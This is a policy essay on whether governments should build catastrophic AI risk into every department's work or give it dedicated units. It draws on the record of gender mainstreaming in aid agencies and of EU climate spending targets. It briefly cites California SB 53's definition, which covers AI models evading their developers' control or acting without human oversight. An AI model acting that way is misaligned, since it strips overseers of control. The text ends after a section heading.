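# Mainstreaming or Ring-Fencing Catastrophic AI Risk in Government and International Institutions

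## What do mainstreaming and ring-fencing mean for catastrophic AI risk?

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence contributes to mass death, very large economic damage or loss of human control, through misuse, accident or the system's own actions. Governments and international organisations that want to reduce this risk can mainstream it, by making it part of every department's ordinary work, or ring-fence it, by reserving a mandate, staff or money that can't be used for anything else. Both terms come from outside AI policy. Aid agencies have had special offices for women's concerns since the 1970s and have tried to mainstream gender equality since the 1990s, and people working on climate change and disaster preparedness have faced much the same choice.

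### What counts as catastrophic

The definition above does not say how much death or damage is enough. California's legislature set numerical thresholds in Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. In *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law firm Goodwin called the Act the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the Act defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

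Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to be doing at least one of these things:

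- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition covers misuse and loss of control but not most accidents. If a model that manages a power grid fails in a cold week and sixty people die, the event seems to fall outside the definition, because the model had not helped anyone build a weapon, committed any of the listed crimes or escaped anyone's control. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere.

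Legislators lowered the threshold to 50 people from more than 100, the figure in an earlier version of the bill summarised by staff of a California State Assembly committee. The difference hardly matters for how a government is organised, but the single-incident condition matters a good deal. It excludes slow harm, however large, such as a million lost jobs or unfair treatment spread over ten million loan decisions.

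### The rest of AI policy

When ministers talk about AI, they largely mean those slow harms, economic growth and competition with other countries. Governments have to choose between mainstreaming and ring-fencing catastrophic risk because the same policy area, and often the same ministry, also covers these other concerns.

*Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023) is a good example of catastrophic risks being treated alongside others. This draft briefing paper for British policymakers, by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and a research group at the Alan Turing Institute, sorts risks by the stage at which they arise. For design and training alone, it lists data privacy, security weaknesses and theft of intellectual property, environmental damage, and dangerous capabilities in models that do not reliably do what their designers intend. Only the last of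 these is mainly about catastrophe. Its recommendations range from watermarks on AI-generated images and statistics on job displacement to a ban on autonomous agents in functions such as the nuclear deterrent.

They defended this breadth by arguing that risks exist on many timescales, that it is often more constructive to sort them by something other than whether they are existential, and that present-day harms remain largely unaddressed and need urgent attention too. This is a serious argument against handling catastrophic risk separately, since someone whom a faulty system has already denied medical care has a fair claim on a regulator's time. But they also said that their framework does not try to quantify risks or compare them with one another. Without an explicit ranking, officials still prioritize some risks over others when they set budgets and decide how ministers spend their time,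 and harms that have not happened yet are at a disadvantage in those decisions.

Concerns about bias and jobs compete with catastrophic risk for attention, but the pursuit of growth and competition can conflict directly with reducing that risk, since a rule that slows a dangerous model also slows a profitable one. Janjeva and colleagues saw this conflict in the British government of 2023, whose white paper on AI gave priority to avoiding anything that might stifle investment, while the Prime Minister routinely talked about AI safety abroad. They attributed the divergence to a lack of agreement about what the risks are, and contrasted AI with climate science, where most experts agree on which dangers matter most.

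### Mainstreaming

The word "mainstreaming" began in education, where it meant teaching children with disabilities alongside everyone else, according to *Mainstreaming Gender Equality* (Risby and Todd, 2011), a synthesis of evaluations for the African Development Bank. Delegates at a 1985 UN conference on women in Nairobi applied it to gender. Most institutions use the definition that the UN Economic and Social Council adopted in July 1997, in its agreed conclusions 1997/2: "the process of assessing the implications for women and men of any planned action", in all areas and at all levels (United Nations, *Mainstreaming the gender perspective into all policies and programmes*, 1997). The assessment was meant to make the concerns of both sexes an integral part of how officials design, carry out, monitor and evaluate policy, with equality as the final goal.

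Applied to catastrophic AI risk, that sentence would require every department to assess how a planned action affects the chance or size of an AI catastrophe, and to keep assessing this after the action begins. A health ministry would do so before paying for a tool that designs proteins, an energy regulator before letting software agents control part of the grid, and a procurement office before buying a model for the whole civil service. The comparison with gender is imperfect because nearly every policy affects women and men, while many have nothing to do with AI disasters. A ministry that runs school meals, for example, might need only one line for an honest assessment.

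The Council asked for both mainstreaming and special units, which people who treat the two as alternatives tend to miss. It stated that mainstreaming does not replace targeted programmes for women, gender units or focal points. (A focal point is an official in an ordinary department who looks after the concern, usually alongside other duties.) It called the location, seniority and resources of these people crucial. It also wanted binding institutional directives rather than optional guidelines, and it wanted senior managers to answer for results. The two approaches come into conflict later, when an organisation adopts the general duty and lets the special unit shrink, and the written commitment fades in practice, which evaluators call policy evaporation.

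### Four things to ring-fence

Ring-fencing a concern can mean reserving any of at least four things for it: a mandate, money, staff, and a reporting line to the top of government. A government can reserve any one of these without the others.

SB 53 is a clear case of a reserved mandate. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the Office summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The Act gives duties to the Attorney General and the state's Department of Technology too. So the legislature ring-fenced the subject in some detail, but assigned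 it to three existing offices that mainly do other work. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies.

Reserving money for a goal takes more than tracking how much is spent on it. Donor governments report their aid to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, with a policy marker, a code that records how far a project serves a given objective. By the OECD's count, aid with gender equality as its principal objective has stayed at around 4% to 5% of the bilateral aid that the marker can apply to. The marker is useful because it makes that share visible, but it doesn't stop a donor from spending less the next year. Ring-fencing the money requires something else, such as a minimum share set in law.

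Ring-fencing of staff usually breaks down when a post reserved for one issue on the organisation chart also carries other duties. The OECD's *An institution that delivers for gender equality* records that most donor countries have dedicated gender staff at headquarters, but many of those posts have further responsibilities, such as equal opportunities in general or relations with multilateral bodies.

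The reporting line is the least visible of the four and may matter most. A review published by the Norwegian government found that the UN Development Programme and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had placed their gender units too low in the hierarchy to influence the whole organisation. The World Bank had given its gender board considerable status, which the reviewers hoped would help, though they could not yet show that it did.

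The women-in-development office at USAID, the American aid agency, is an example of a government reserving some of these but not others. It had a broad mandate to bring women into the agency's projects. According to a 1981 account reproduced by Risby and Todd, its programme budget had never exceeded a million dollars a year, and its position in the agency let it urge other offices to act but not give them technical help or project money. It relied for its data on field missions that resisted it and had become very good at complying on paper. When a government is said to "have a unit" for catastrophic AI risk, it is therefore worth asking which of the four the unit holds.

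### The range of arrangements

Between a pure general duty and a fully separate body there are several stopping places.

- A general duty on all departments. In Canada, as the OECD's *Roles and responsibilities are clearly assigned across the government* describes it, gender-based analysis was every department's responsibility, and one agency, Status of Women Canada, led the work and trained the others.
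- Focal points. Many donor countries run networks of gender focal points across their ministries and embassies. At least one brings them all together for a conference every year.
- A dedicated unit inside a department, meaning an office whose main or only task is the concern. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sits inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside the Department of Commerce.
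- A standalone statutory body. The British parliament created the Climate Change Committee by law in 2008, so closing it would generally take another law. UN Women, which the UN set up in 2010 to gather its scattered work on gender equality, is a rough international equivalent.
- The twin-track approach, which combines a dedicated unit that has its own resources with duties on other departments. Risby and Todd quote a description of such an arrangement in a development agency, with a central gender unit that oversees and monitors policy and a web of specialists spread through the rest of the institution.

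The term "twin-track" comes from aid policy, where it mostly describes programmes. The OECD's *Gender Equality and the Empowerment of Women and Girls* applies it to donors who fund projects dedicated to gender equality and also build gender equality into all their other projects. The term can easily be extended to offices and duties, but an organisation can have twin-track spending with nobody senior in charge of it.

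Real arrangements seldom match a single entry on the list. Canada's general duty came with a lead agency, so it is partway to twin-track. SB 53 falls between a general duty and a dedicated unit because it gives generalists a precise mandate.

### The dilemma

The OECD's *Mainstreaming Gender Equality* (2011), a short version of Risby and Todd's synthesis, describes both standard failures. A mainstreamed issue can disappear, since "in becoming the responsibility of everyone it becomes the responsibility of none." The evaluations also showed that when managers hand the issue to specialists who lack authority and resources, colleagues see those specialists as internal lobbyists who do not appreciate the wider context, and easily ignore them.

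Being separate does not by itself protect an office from this. By 2004, 165 countries had some national body for the advancement of women, but a United Nations paper found that the early ones tended to be isolated within the bureaucracy, short of staff and money, and unclear about their mandates. The OECD's *Institutional accountability* quotes a 2015 finding by Sweden's audit office that the separate organisation of the government's special gender initiative was one obstacle to lasting results.

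The case for mainstreaming AI risk is that other parts of government hold many of the powers needed to act on it. An AI unit can test models and write advice, but health agencies watch for outbreaks, police and cyber-defence agencies pursue attackers, and finance ministries fund all of this work. Janjeva and colleagues held that rules for particular sectors are therefore necessary but not sufficient, because general-purpose models cross every sector and somebody has to coordinate. The case for a separate unit rests more on attention and skill. Few officials can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and a busy department will first do what its minister has to answer for this month.

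The right balance between mainstreaming and ring-fencing probably differs among catastrophic risks. Two of the behaviours that California's legislators listed, helping with weapons and with cyberattacks, already fall within the remit of officials in counter-proliferation, biosecurity and cyber-defence. A duty to take account of AI could plausibly work there because it adds to a job that somebody is already doing. But few if any ordinary ministries have ever been responsible for models that evade their developers' control, so a duty spread across all of them would fall on people with no reason to think about the problem and no training to do so.

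### What there is to go on

Gender equality has by far the longest written record of attempts at both mainstreaming and ring-fencing, but the record has gaps. Risby and Todd found about 100 evaluations from 1990 to 2010 and kept the 26 that dealt with gender across a theme or a whole organisation, excluding management's reviews of itself. Most donors had no system for recording results, so the evaluations cover what happened to the policy inside the organisation much more than what happened to women. Evaluators most often recommend incentives and accountability for managers, but Risby and Todd warned that discussion of this remedy was almost entirely hypothetical because hardly any organisation had built such a system. The OECD listed the teams, units, advisers and networks that donors use and said that more evaluation of how these structures affect results would be useful, so even this field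 mostly lacks a direct comparison between them.

Climate policy also has a large body of evaluations. There are fewer evaluations of policy on rare disasters, though some of those cases are more similar to AI. The AI record is only a few years long. The British and American institutes date from late 2023, and California's Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first annual summary of safety incidents until 2027.

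## What happened to gender equality in separate units and as everyone's job?

Aid agencies first gave gender equality to separate units, then made it everyone's job. By the mid-1980s, critics were calling the units of the 1970s marginal. The second approach followed the UN's 1995 conference on women in Beijing, and by 2011 evaluators considered it a failure too. This is probably the closest thing there is to a long experiment with the two approaches, but it's a messy one because the agencies didn't run them side by side and the goal became more ambitious just as responsibility for it spread.

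### The women-in-development offices

A group of development professionals in Washington coined the phrase "women in development" in the early 1970s. They drew on Ester Boserup's research, published in 1970, which showed that women were heavily involved in farming in countries where planners thought of them as housewives. Advocates argued that projects that ignored these workers would work better if they included them.

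That argument was easy to accept because, as Risby and Todd point out, it threatened nobody. A manager could attach a women's component to an irrigation scheme without changing the scheme, count the women who took part, and add up the totals across the agency.

The World Bank and USAID both set up offices on this basis. The USAID office had a small budget and no power over projects. According to Staudt's 1981 account, its staff were all women in a male-dominated bureaucracy, and they also faced tokenism.

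Because these offices had so little say over ordinary projects, agencies tended to run women's projects in isolation or add them to conventional ones. Risby and Todd cite research showing that most of the income-generating projects did not work. They also cite a 1995 study by Razavi and Miller as evidence that projects to give women new production technology often added to their workload. Over time top managers moved on to subjects they thought mattered more for their organisations' reputations, and money and staff moved with them.

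The Netherlands tried harder than most. Under a programme of action from 1987, its aid ministry posted specialists to embassies, trained policymakers, and adopted papers and plans for sectors and countries. In 1991, evaluators found that embassy and ministry staff knew most of the papers but didn't use them, and that project staff usually didn't know they existed. In 1992, the ministry replaced the checklists it had drawn up in the early 1980s with a screening test that new projects had to pass. Most staff treated the test as a formality, and once a project passed, the emphasis on women tended to disappear.

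The Dutch programme expected every embassy to use a policy paper and every project to pass a test, so it was already a general duty. It failed in the 1980s and early 1990s in much the same way that general duties failed in the 2000s, when agencies called them mainstreaming. This complicates the usual account, in which separate offices failed and agencies then turned to mainstreaming as the remedy.

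### The move to everyone's job

By the mid-1980s critics had concluded that the women-in-development approach had not changed relations between men and women. They proposed "gender and development", which starts from unequal power rather than from women's absence from projects. Mainstreaming became the way to put this into practice, and nearly every donor and most governments adopted it after the 1995 UN women's conference in Beijing.

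Agencies took on a harder goal and a looser structure at about the same time, so when the results disappointed, nobody could be sure which change was responsible. Staff didn't always understand the new concept, and partner governments were reluctant to change their own power structures at a donor's request. Many projects went back to making sure that women got some of the benefits, and reported this under the new heading.

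Hannan notes in *Gender Mainstreaming* (2011) that the Beijing platform called for a "dual approach" that combined mainstreaming with targeted measures. Mainstreaming therefore did not oblige an agency to close its gender unit. Hannan complains that people falsely claimed mainstreaming meant removing specific attention and money, and used the claim as an excuse to dismantle existing units and funds or to discourage new ones.

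Evaluations support her factual claims, though not always her claims about motive. The European Commission cut its main fund for gender mainstreaming just as its programme of action was due to start, according to a 2003 evaluation. The World Food Programme disbanded its gender unit, which many of its staff and partners saw as a dramatic sign that gender mattered less. Over about ten years, evaluations of eight agencies, including UNICEF, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the Swedish and Canadian aid agencies, reported some mix of disbanded departments, specialists cut or not replaced, and remaining staff who were junior or part-time.

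Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) is the clearest example of what happened when gender equality became everyone's job. DFID never built a corps of gender specialists. It gave the subject to its social development advisers, who concentrated on other things, notably poverty reduction. It required gender training until the late 1990s, then folded it into technical courses, where it more or less stopped. Evaluators visited three large country offices, in Bosnia-Kosovo, India and Nigeria, and found no one who could remember receiving any. DFID also published a manual on gender mainstreaming that anyone could download and that the evaluators called excellent, but the staff they interviewed were not familiar with it. DFID could no longer do much of the work in-house, so it hired outsiders, who took their knowledge with them when they left. In principle every member of staff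 was responsible, but the evaluators concluded that "diffused responsibility all too easily equates to no responsibility".

This is fairly strong evidence against relying on a general duty alone, because DFID had money and wasn't hostile to the goal. It was active on gender in international policy and research throughout, but nobody at country level faced consequences at work if nothing happened.

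### How a policy evaporates

Longwe's *The evaporation of gender policies in the patriarchal cooking pot* (1997) gave an early account of this process. It describes the typical international development agency as a pot in which gender policies boil away, because they threaten the agency's own patriarchal tradition and would upset its cosy, "brotherly" relationship with the governments that receive its aid. On this account, gender policies fade because people in the agency stand to lose from their success, rather than through carelessness.

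Later evaluators mostly blamed overload or competing priorities, an explanation that appears in 16 of the 26 evaluations Risby and Todd examined. Each new priority came with its own toolkit, guidelines and training, and managers never dropped an old one. One evaluation summed up the staff's view as "When you have 50 priorities, you have none."

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is overload, an agency can fix it by choosing fewer priorities. If the problem is patriarchal resistance, gender will be the first priority cut when the agency shortens its list. The difference also matters for mainstreaming other subjects, which can all suffer from overload but don't face patriarchal resistance.

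*Gender Mainstreaming and Evaluation in the EU* (Minto and Mergaert, 2018) is one of the few relevant comparisons. It covers two practices that the European Commission tried to spread across its departments, policy evaluation from the 1980s and gender mainstreaming from the 1990s. Minto and Mergaert rated each practice low, medium or high on five dimensions: formal adoption, structures and procedures, quality, accountability and compliance, and stability. Evaluation rated medium to high, while gender mainstreaming was relatively weak. If officials had simply been overloaded, both practices would probably have suffered.

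Their explanation resembles Longwe's. Officials who pride themselves on neutrality see evaluation as sound management but equality as a political cause, so neglecting equality breaks the written rules without violating their informal norms. The Commission added its gender rules to its old ways of working without replacing them, which political scientists call "layering".

I'd be too quick to call this decisive for resistance, and so would anyone else, since evaluation had other advantages.

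Evaluation started about a decade before gender mainstreaming. Departments with large budgets first used it to check how money was spent, and the Commission later tied it to its campaign for better regulation. Comparing only these two cases can't show whether gender mainstreaming did less well because of hostility to equality or because managers found evaluation more useful.

van Eerdewijk (2014), in *The Micropolitics of Evaporation*, followed the process down to the desk. She studied two instruments that Dutch development agencies had used since the mid-1990s, gender targets and gender assessments, and compared their design on paper with their use in practice. She found two breaks. One lay between the policy of the organisation and the work of its operational staff. The other lay between the administrative side of the instrument and the idea behind it, so that an official could complete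 the procedure while the concept of gender shrank to something small and convenient. Both could happen because the agencies had left the change to individuals and had not made it the institution's business.

The 2011 synthesis contains many examples of the second break. In 2001 and 2002 Norad, the Norwegian aid agency, wrote a gender component into the terms of reference for all its studies of private-sector development. The consultants discussed women in the description of the problem but usually left them out of the proposed activities. Staff at the World Food Programme repeated stock phrases from the gender policy throughout their performance reports, so nobody could tell from the reports who was able to do the work. No one in these cases refused to comply, so a compliance check would have found nothing wrong.

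### What the 26 evaluations found

Risby and Todd worked from documents. They wrote a protocol for extracting information, tested it on five of the 26 evaluations, and then coded them all. They took the codes from a "theory of change" (a map of the steps by which an activity is supposed to lead to its goal) that they had built from the UN's 1997 principles. According to this theory, mainstreaming needs effective leadership, enough money and staff, suitable procedures, and incentives with accountability.

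They drew six conclusions:

- Leaders supported the policy for a few years and then lost interest. Commitment rose around Beijing and had waned by the end of the 1990s. Norad made women and gender equality a priority in 1997. By the mid-2000s this had almost vanished behind the Millennium Development Goals, anti-corruption, HIV/AIDS, the environment and rights.
- Nobody had to answer for results. At UNICEF, only 2 of 94 interviewees who were not focal points had gender equality among their key assignments.
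- Agencies provided too little money and too few people, and most could not say how much they were spending. In 2009 the World Bank had 267 staff formally assigned to the environment and 16 to gender.
- Tools came in with each new policy and soon fell out of use. In 22 of the 26 evaluations, gender analysis was too thin to affect the agency's work. Canada's aid agency required it everywhere, but 23% of the projects and programmes that its evaluators examined had none, and another 67% had some that fell short of the policy, which leaves about a tenth that complied.
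- Monitoring was so poor that results stayed invisible. A Norad review of 63 evaluations found that 38 did not mention gender at all. Without visible results, staff had less reason to bother next time.
- Newer forms of aid left gender out. When donors moved from projects to lending in support of a government's own policies, they depended on what that government asked for. Of 307 such World Bank operations, 53 included at least one measure related to women or gender.

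The first, third and fourth conclusions rest on a lot of consistent detail from agencies that had little reason to criticise themselves. The theory that ties them together is harder to assess. Risby and Todd coded for four drivers and reported that all four were weak, but they had no successful agency to compare with the failures. According to the OECD summary, no development organisation had built gender equality into its "DNA". So there is good evidence that the four drivers were weak, but little evidence of what would have happened if an agency had strengthened them.

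The evidence behind the sixth conclusion is also disputed. IFAD's *Gender Equality and Development Evaluation Units* (2012) compares 11 agencies' evaluations for the development banks' evaluation offices. It reports a survey in which 87% of 167 World Bank staff named lack of demand from client countries as the main obstacle. Several people in those countries replied that demand depends on whom the Bank asks. The Bank mostly talked to finance ministries and other line ministries.

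Agencies used gender focal points as a cheap substitute for specialists. At UNDP they were often the most junior staff, with no job description. Norad's network of focal points, which dated from the late 1990s, had collapsed by 2004 because it lacked status, a mandate and support from managers. In 2002 the focal points at Sweden's aid agency knew the subject in detail, so their colleagues in the embassies left gender to them and stopped thinking about it. In 2010 evaluators found the same agency's focal points overburdened and still struggling to influence anyone. Giving a subject to a knowledgeable part-time focal point can therefore isolate it nearly as much as giving it to a separate unit.

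According to the OECD summary, agencies often cut gender expertise before other work when budgets tightened. The Asian Development Bank's policy called for four gender specialists at headquarters, but from 2005 to 2008 the bank had two, and it trained far fewer staff than planned. It did better with specialists recruited locally in six member countries. Governments and visiting staff valued their help, and the arrangement is one of the few clear successes in the synthesis. But the bank paid them from temporary technical-assistance funds, so their posts could end when the funds ran out.

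### What the policy marker records

Under the OECD's gender equality marker, donors score a project as "principal" if gender equality is its main purpose, "significant" if equality is a deliberate but secondary aim, and zero if it is neither. Principal projects correspond roughly to ring-fencing, and significant projects to mainstreaming, since donors have built equality into work with another main purpose.

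The scores depend on the judgement of the people who assign them. DFID's evaluators found in 2006 that the score mainly recorded intentions when a project was designed, and was not a reliable guide to what happened afterwards. Officials in different countries also read the categories differently. DFID scored its budget support to Uganda, which is money paid into the government's general budget, as principal, though it's hard to see how such support could have gender equality as its main purpose. It scored the same kind of support to Ethiopia as significant, and gave no gender score to more than 80% of its budget support overall.

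So the 4% to 5% of aid with a principal score is a high estimate of reserved money. Donors can inflate the significant category even more easily, because they can list equality as a secondary aim of almost any school or clinic. Switzerland's aid agency based a checklist for project proposals on the marker, but the checklist was voluntary and senior managers did not follow up on it.

### Accountability, the remedy that agencies hardly tried

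Twenty of the 26 evaluations stressed incentives, and many recommended holding managers accountable for results through their appraisals, pay and promotion. The World Bank's record shows why Risby and Todd were cautious about this remedy. In 1995 the Bank's evaluators called for incentives to use gender training. In 2005 they found that no procedure required a gender review at any stage of a project, although the Bank had such reviews for its safeguard policies, which protect people and the environment from harm. In 2010 they reported that the accountability system in the Bank's 2001 gender strategy had never come into operation.

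Norway's action plan for 2007 to 2010 required units to draw up gender plans. Managers resisted, arguing that the agency already had an established reporting system and should not have separate planning and reporting lines. They were using the argument for mainstreaming to avoid the one requirement that would have shown whether they were mainstreaming gender.

AusAid, the Australian aid agency, is the partial exception. Staff made uneven use of its first gender action plan, adopted in 2001. A second plan in 2008 made monitoring and annual reviews compulsory. The agency also made senior and middle managers directly responsible for results and went from one gender specialist to six, including one at director level. Risby and Todd treat this as the best practice they found, and it may well be. But the evidence comes largely from AusAid's own performance report for 2006–07, which is too early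 to show what the 2008 rules achieved. In that report, AusAid expected to keep relying on measures of inputs and processes for some time. AusAid also strengthened its specialists and its general duties together, so its experience doesn't show which of the two was responsible for any improvement.

The Food and Agriculture Organization later put action on gender equality into every senior manager's performance contract. Other UN bodies were trying scorecards and gender audits, which Hannan thought could help if they inspired staff and did not just make them comply.

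### Concentrating on a few sectors

Given this record, Risby and Todd suggested that it might be time to try something else and set out four options. Two concern aid techniques and monitoring. The other two in effect retreat from the idea that gender equality belongs everywhere. "WID plus" would return to projects that directly empower women, with a better analysis of power than in the 1970s. "Gender focusing" would concentrate on sectors where gender work was already established, mainly education and health, and later extend it to one or two others, such as labour markets or microfinance.

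The argument for focusing gender equality work on education and health is practical. Staff in schools and clinics can see why differences between girls and boys or women and men matter to their own results, they can count the outcomes, and partner governments want the work. Agencies had failed to repeat these successes in sectors such as infrastructure. In Kenya, district engineers called sessions on cross-cutting issues, run by trainers working with Swedish aid, an eye-opener. But the trainers thought it unrealistic to expect the engineers to champion the subject, because they were judged on the quality of the roads under their performance contracts.

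Focusing in this way gives up on the places where nobody is paying attention, and Risby and Todd admit that for most donors it would largely be business as usual. The World Bank had also already tried something like it. In 2003 the Bank narrowed its policy so that staff would diagnose gender issues country by country, choose priority sectors, and act only in those. Its own evaluators later recommended bringing back a requirement for each project, though they saw some merit in focusing on the countries with the greatest inequality. The Bank never built the accountability system that was supposed to go with the narrower policy, so this was hardly a fair trial of focusing either. The Inter-American Development Bank went the other way in 2010 and made gender partly a safeguard, requiring staff to prevent harm to women or men as well as promote equality.

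IFAD's comparison of 11 agencies included some where a central unit classified and monitored projects and others that spread this work widely and kept a small policy unit. The evaluations lacked the data to show which worked better. An evaluation of UN-Habitat, the UN's agency for human settlements, suggested that high-level political commitment made the difference whatever the structure. That fits the rest of the record, but it is an uncomfortable conclusion for anyone designing an institution, because commitment from the top is what faded. IFAD's comparison is also not independent of Risby and Todd's, since it includes their synthesis and several of the same evaluations.

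One result in the review is more encouraging for general duties. The reviewers also read 59 evaluations of projects and programmes that were not about gender, and found that evaluation units with clear directives to consider gender in every evaluation did better at it. The sample is small, but the duty was specific, it applied to a trained group with a defined product, and someone could check whether the group had fulfilled it.

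### The case for building it in

Hannan, at Lund University in Sweden, argued that it was premature to call mainstreaming a failure, because no organisation had ever invested enough in it. She saw the failure as one of implementation. She also said that those who rejected mainstreaming had offered no viable alternative, and she blamed poor results partly on the "continued separateness" of gender work. For example, agencies wrote good gender guidelines but left gender out of the sector guidelines that staff actually used.

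This argument has some merit, since no one would judge a drug by patients who didn't take it. But if nearly every agency found mainstreaming too hard to carry out over fifteen years, that counts against mainstreaming itself. Hannan herself opened her essay by saying that a strategy can only be as good as its implementation. A government choosing an arrangement now has to allow for how officials are likely to carry it out.

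Sweden's national audit office offers better support for her side. In a 2015 audit, quoted in OECD's *Government institutions are accountable for integrating gender equality into policy making*, the office criticised the separate organisation of the government's special initiative. It also found that results were, as a rule, more likely to become permanent when agencies had linked them to or built them into their ordinary systems.

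The Swedish audit and the aid evaluations probably reached different conclusions because they covered different stages. The audit examined what happens to results after a special initiative has produced them, and found that they last better in the ordinary system. The aid evaluations, which found that whatever agencies built into the ordinary system disappeared, mostly covered agencies that had asked that system to produce results in the first place, without much money or anyone to push for them. If this reading is right, special initiatives are good for starting work but bad for sustaining it. The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from one audit in a country where gender equality has unusually broad political support.

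Spain combined the two approaches in law. Its 2007 equality act required every ministry to assign one unit to advise on gender impact and oversee compliance, and the Women's Institute, created by law in 1983, trained the staff of those units. The OECD describes the arrangement as an example to others but reports no results for it.

### Thirty years after Beijing

The UN adopted a system-wide policy on gender equality in 2006, but Hannan reported that its agencies were largely left to rely on their own resources and that leadership from headquarters had become weak. She hoped that the newly created UN Women would restore that leadership.

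In *Introduction to the Research Handbook on Gender Mainstreaming*, written for the thirtieth anniversary of mainstreaming, Ahrens, D'Agostino and colleagues call its results mixed and sometimes disappointing, and ask whether to celebrate or mourn. They do see one large gain. Researchers and officials in fields as remote from gender as space policy now accept that decisions there affect women and men differently, even where nobody acts on it.

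They also describe a threat that the 2011 evaluators did not have to consider. Populist and conservative politicians in several parts of the world now openly attack gender equality, and governments and institutions are removing words such as "gender", "bias" and "diversity" from official use. The earlier evaporation happened among people who said they supported the policy. A mainstreamed duty is vulnerable to open opponents because it exists mainly as words in guidelines and job descriptions, which a new government can delete.

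Separate bodies have not been safe either. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025, leaving the agency's gender work, which had begun with the women-in-development office of the 1970s, without an agency to run it. That September, the UN Secretary-General's reform programme, UN80, suggested merging UN Women with the UN's population fund, UNFPA, mainly because money was short. UN Women was itself formed by a merger fifteen years earlier, which was meant to give gender equality a stronger voice.

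## Did climate policy fare better as a shared goal?

Climate policy has fared somewhat better than gender equality as a shared goal, partly because officials can measure emissions in tonnes and spending in euros. A government can therefore set a numerical target for its whole budget and check later whether it was met. The European Union did this from 2014, when it promised that a fixed share of its budget would serve climate goals, and it has since raised that share. But auditors found that about a third of the climate spending the EU reported for the first seven years shouldn't have been counted. Researchers found similar or larger errors in individual countries' reported climate aid.

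### Counting spending at 0, 40 or 100 per cent

The European Council, where the heads of EU governments meet, agreed in 2013 that climate action would make up at least 20% of EU spending from 2014 to 2020. The EU kept this money in its programmes for farming, regional development, transport, research and foreign aid instead of putting it in a climate fund. The European Commission, which runs the budget, worked out how much of each programme helped the climate.

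To do this, the Commission gave each kind of spending a coefficient. Spending counted at 100% if the Commission expected it to contribute significantly to climate goals, 40% if it expected a moderate contribution, and 0% otherwise. The Commission adapted the scheme from the OECD's Rio markers, which donors have applied to aid projects since 1998, much as they apply the gender policy marker. The OECD meant the markers to give a rough indication, but the Commission used its version to calculate amounts in euros.

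Suppose the EU budget has a €100 million line for rural development. Officials plan to spend €10 million on restoring peat bogs, which store carbon, €50 million on renewing villages and €40 million on local roads. The bogs count at 100% and add €10 million to the EU's climate total. The villages count at 40% and add €20 million, and the roads add nothing. The line contributes €30 million in all, or 30% of its value.

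Suppose an auditor visits the villages and finds that nearly all the money went on squares and community halls. If the villages count at 0%, the line contributes only €10 million to the climate figure, two thirds less than before, although the projects haven't changed. The roads probably add traffic and emissions, but they don't reduce the total in either calculation because the scheme has no negative coefficient.

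### What the auditors found

In June 2021 the Commission reported that the EU had spent €216 billion, or 20.1% of its 2014–2020 budget, on climate action and had met its target. The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) put the figure at about €144 billion, or 13%. The auditors kept the Commission's three coefficients but reassigned them using scientific studies, evaluations and their earlier audits. They called their figures indicative.

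Farming accounted for almost €60 billion of the €72 billion gap. These were the main items:

| Farm spending | Climate contribution the Commission reported (€ billion) | Likely overstatement (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct payments to farmers, apart from "greening" | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Payments to farms in areas with natural constraints | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| Village renewal and community-led local development | 11.6 | 11.6 |
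| Agri-environment-climate measures | 15.7 | 9.4 |
| Organic farming | 7.5 | 4.5 |

The first item is a large sum with a weak link to climate. Farmers who receive direct payments have to follow rules on matters such as soil erosion, and they can lose money if they break them. The Commission used 20% as a proxy for the penalty. It rated that fifth of the payments a moderate contribution to climate action and counted 40% of it, or 8% of all direct payments, as climate spending. The European Court of Auditors found that actual penalties were far below 20%, that farmers often got only a warning, and that small farmers faced no penalty. The village projects had an even weaker link to climate. Of the 17 the auditors sampled, ten were for local roads and two had some connection with climate.

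The Commission also counted rail projects inconsistently, as 100% climate spending in one fund and 40% in others. Late in the period, it recalculated the climate contribution of transport and energy projects in the Connecting Europe Facility, the EU's infrastructure programme, using the coefficients written for the next budget. This raised the programme's contribution from €11 billion to €21 billion. Without that change, on these figures, the EU would have reported about 19% and narrowly missed its target.

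If anything, the auditors' 13% is too high. They left in €28 billion for "greening", the part of farmers' direct payments tied to environmental practices, because it complied with the Commission's method. But studies they cited found that greening had changed farming practice on only 2% to 5% of farmland, since most farmers already did what it required. Agricultural funding made up half of the EU's reported climate spending, and farm emissions had not fallen since 2010.

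The target may still have helped, since the EU might have spent less than €144 billion without it, but the auditors did not try to estimate what would have happened. They found that the Commission had no system for monitoring climate results. They had recommended one in 2016, but the Commission declined because of the administrative burden on member states. France accepts more of that burden by scoring its national budget on several environmental aims, including climate, and recording harmful as well as helpful spending. For 2020, the French government rated 6.6% of its budget as favourable to the environment and 1.7% as unfavourable.

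### A higher target and fewer dedicated funds

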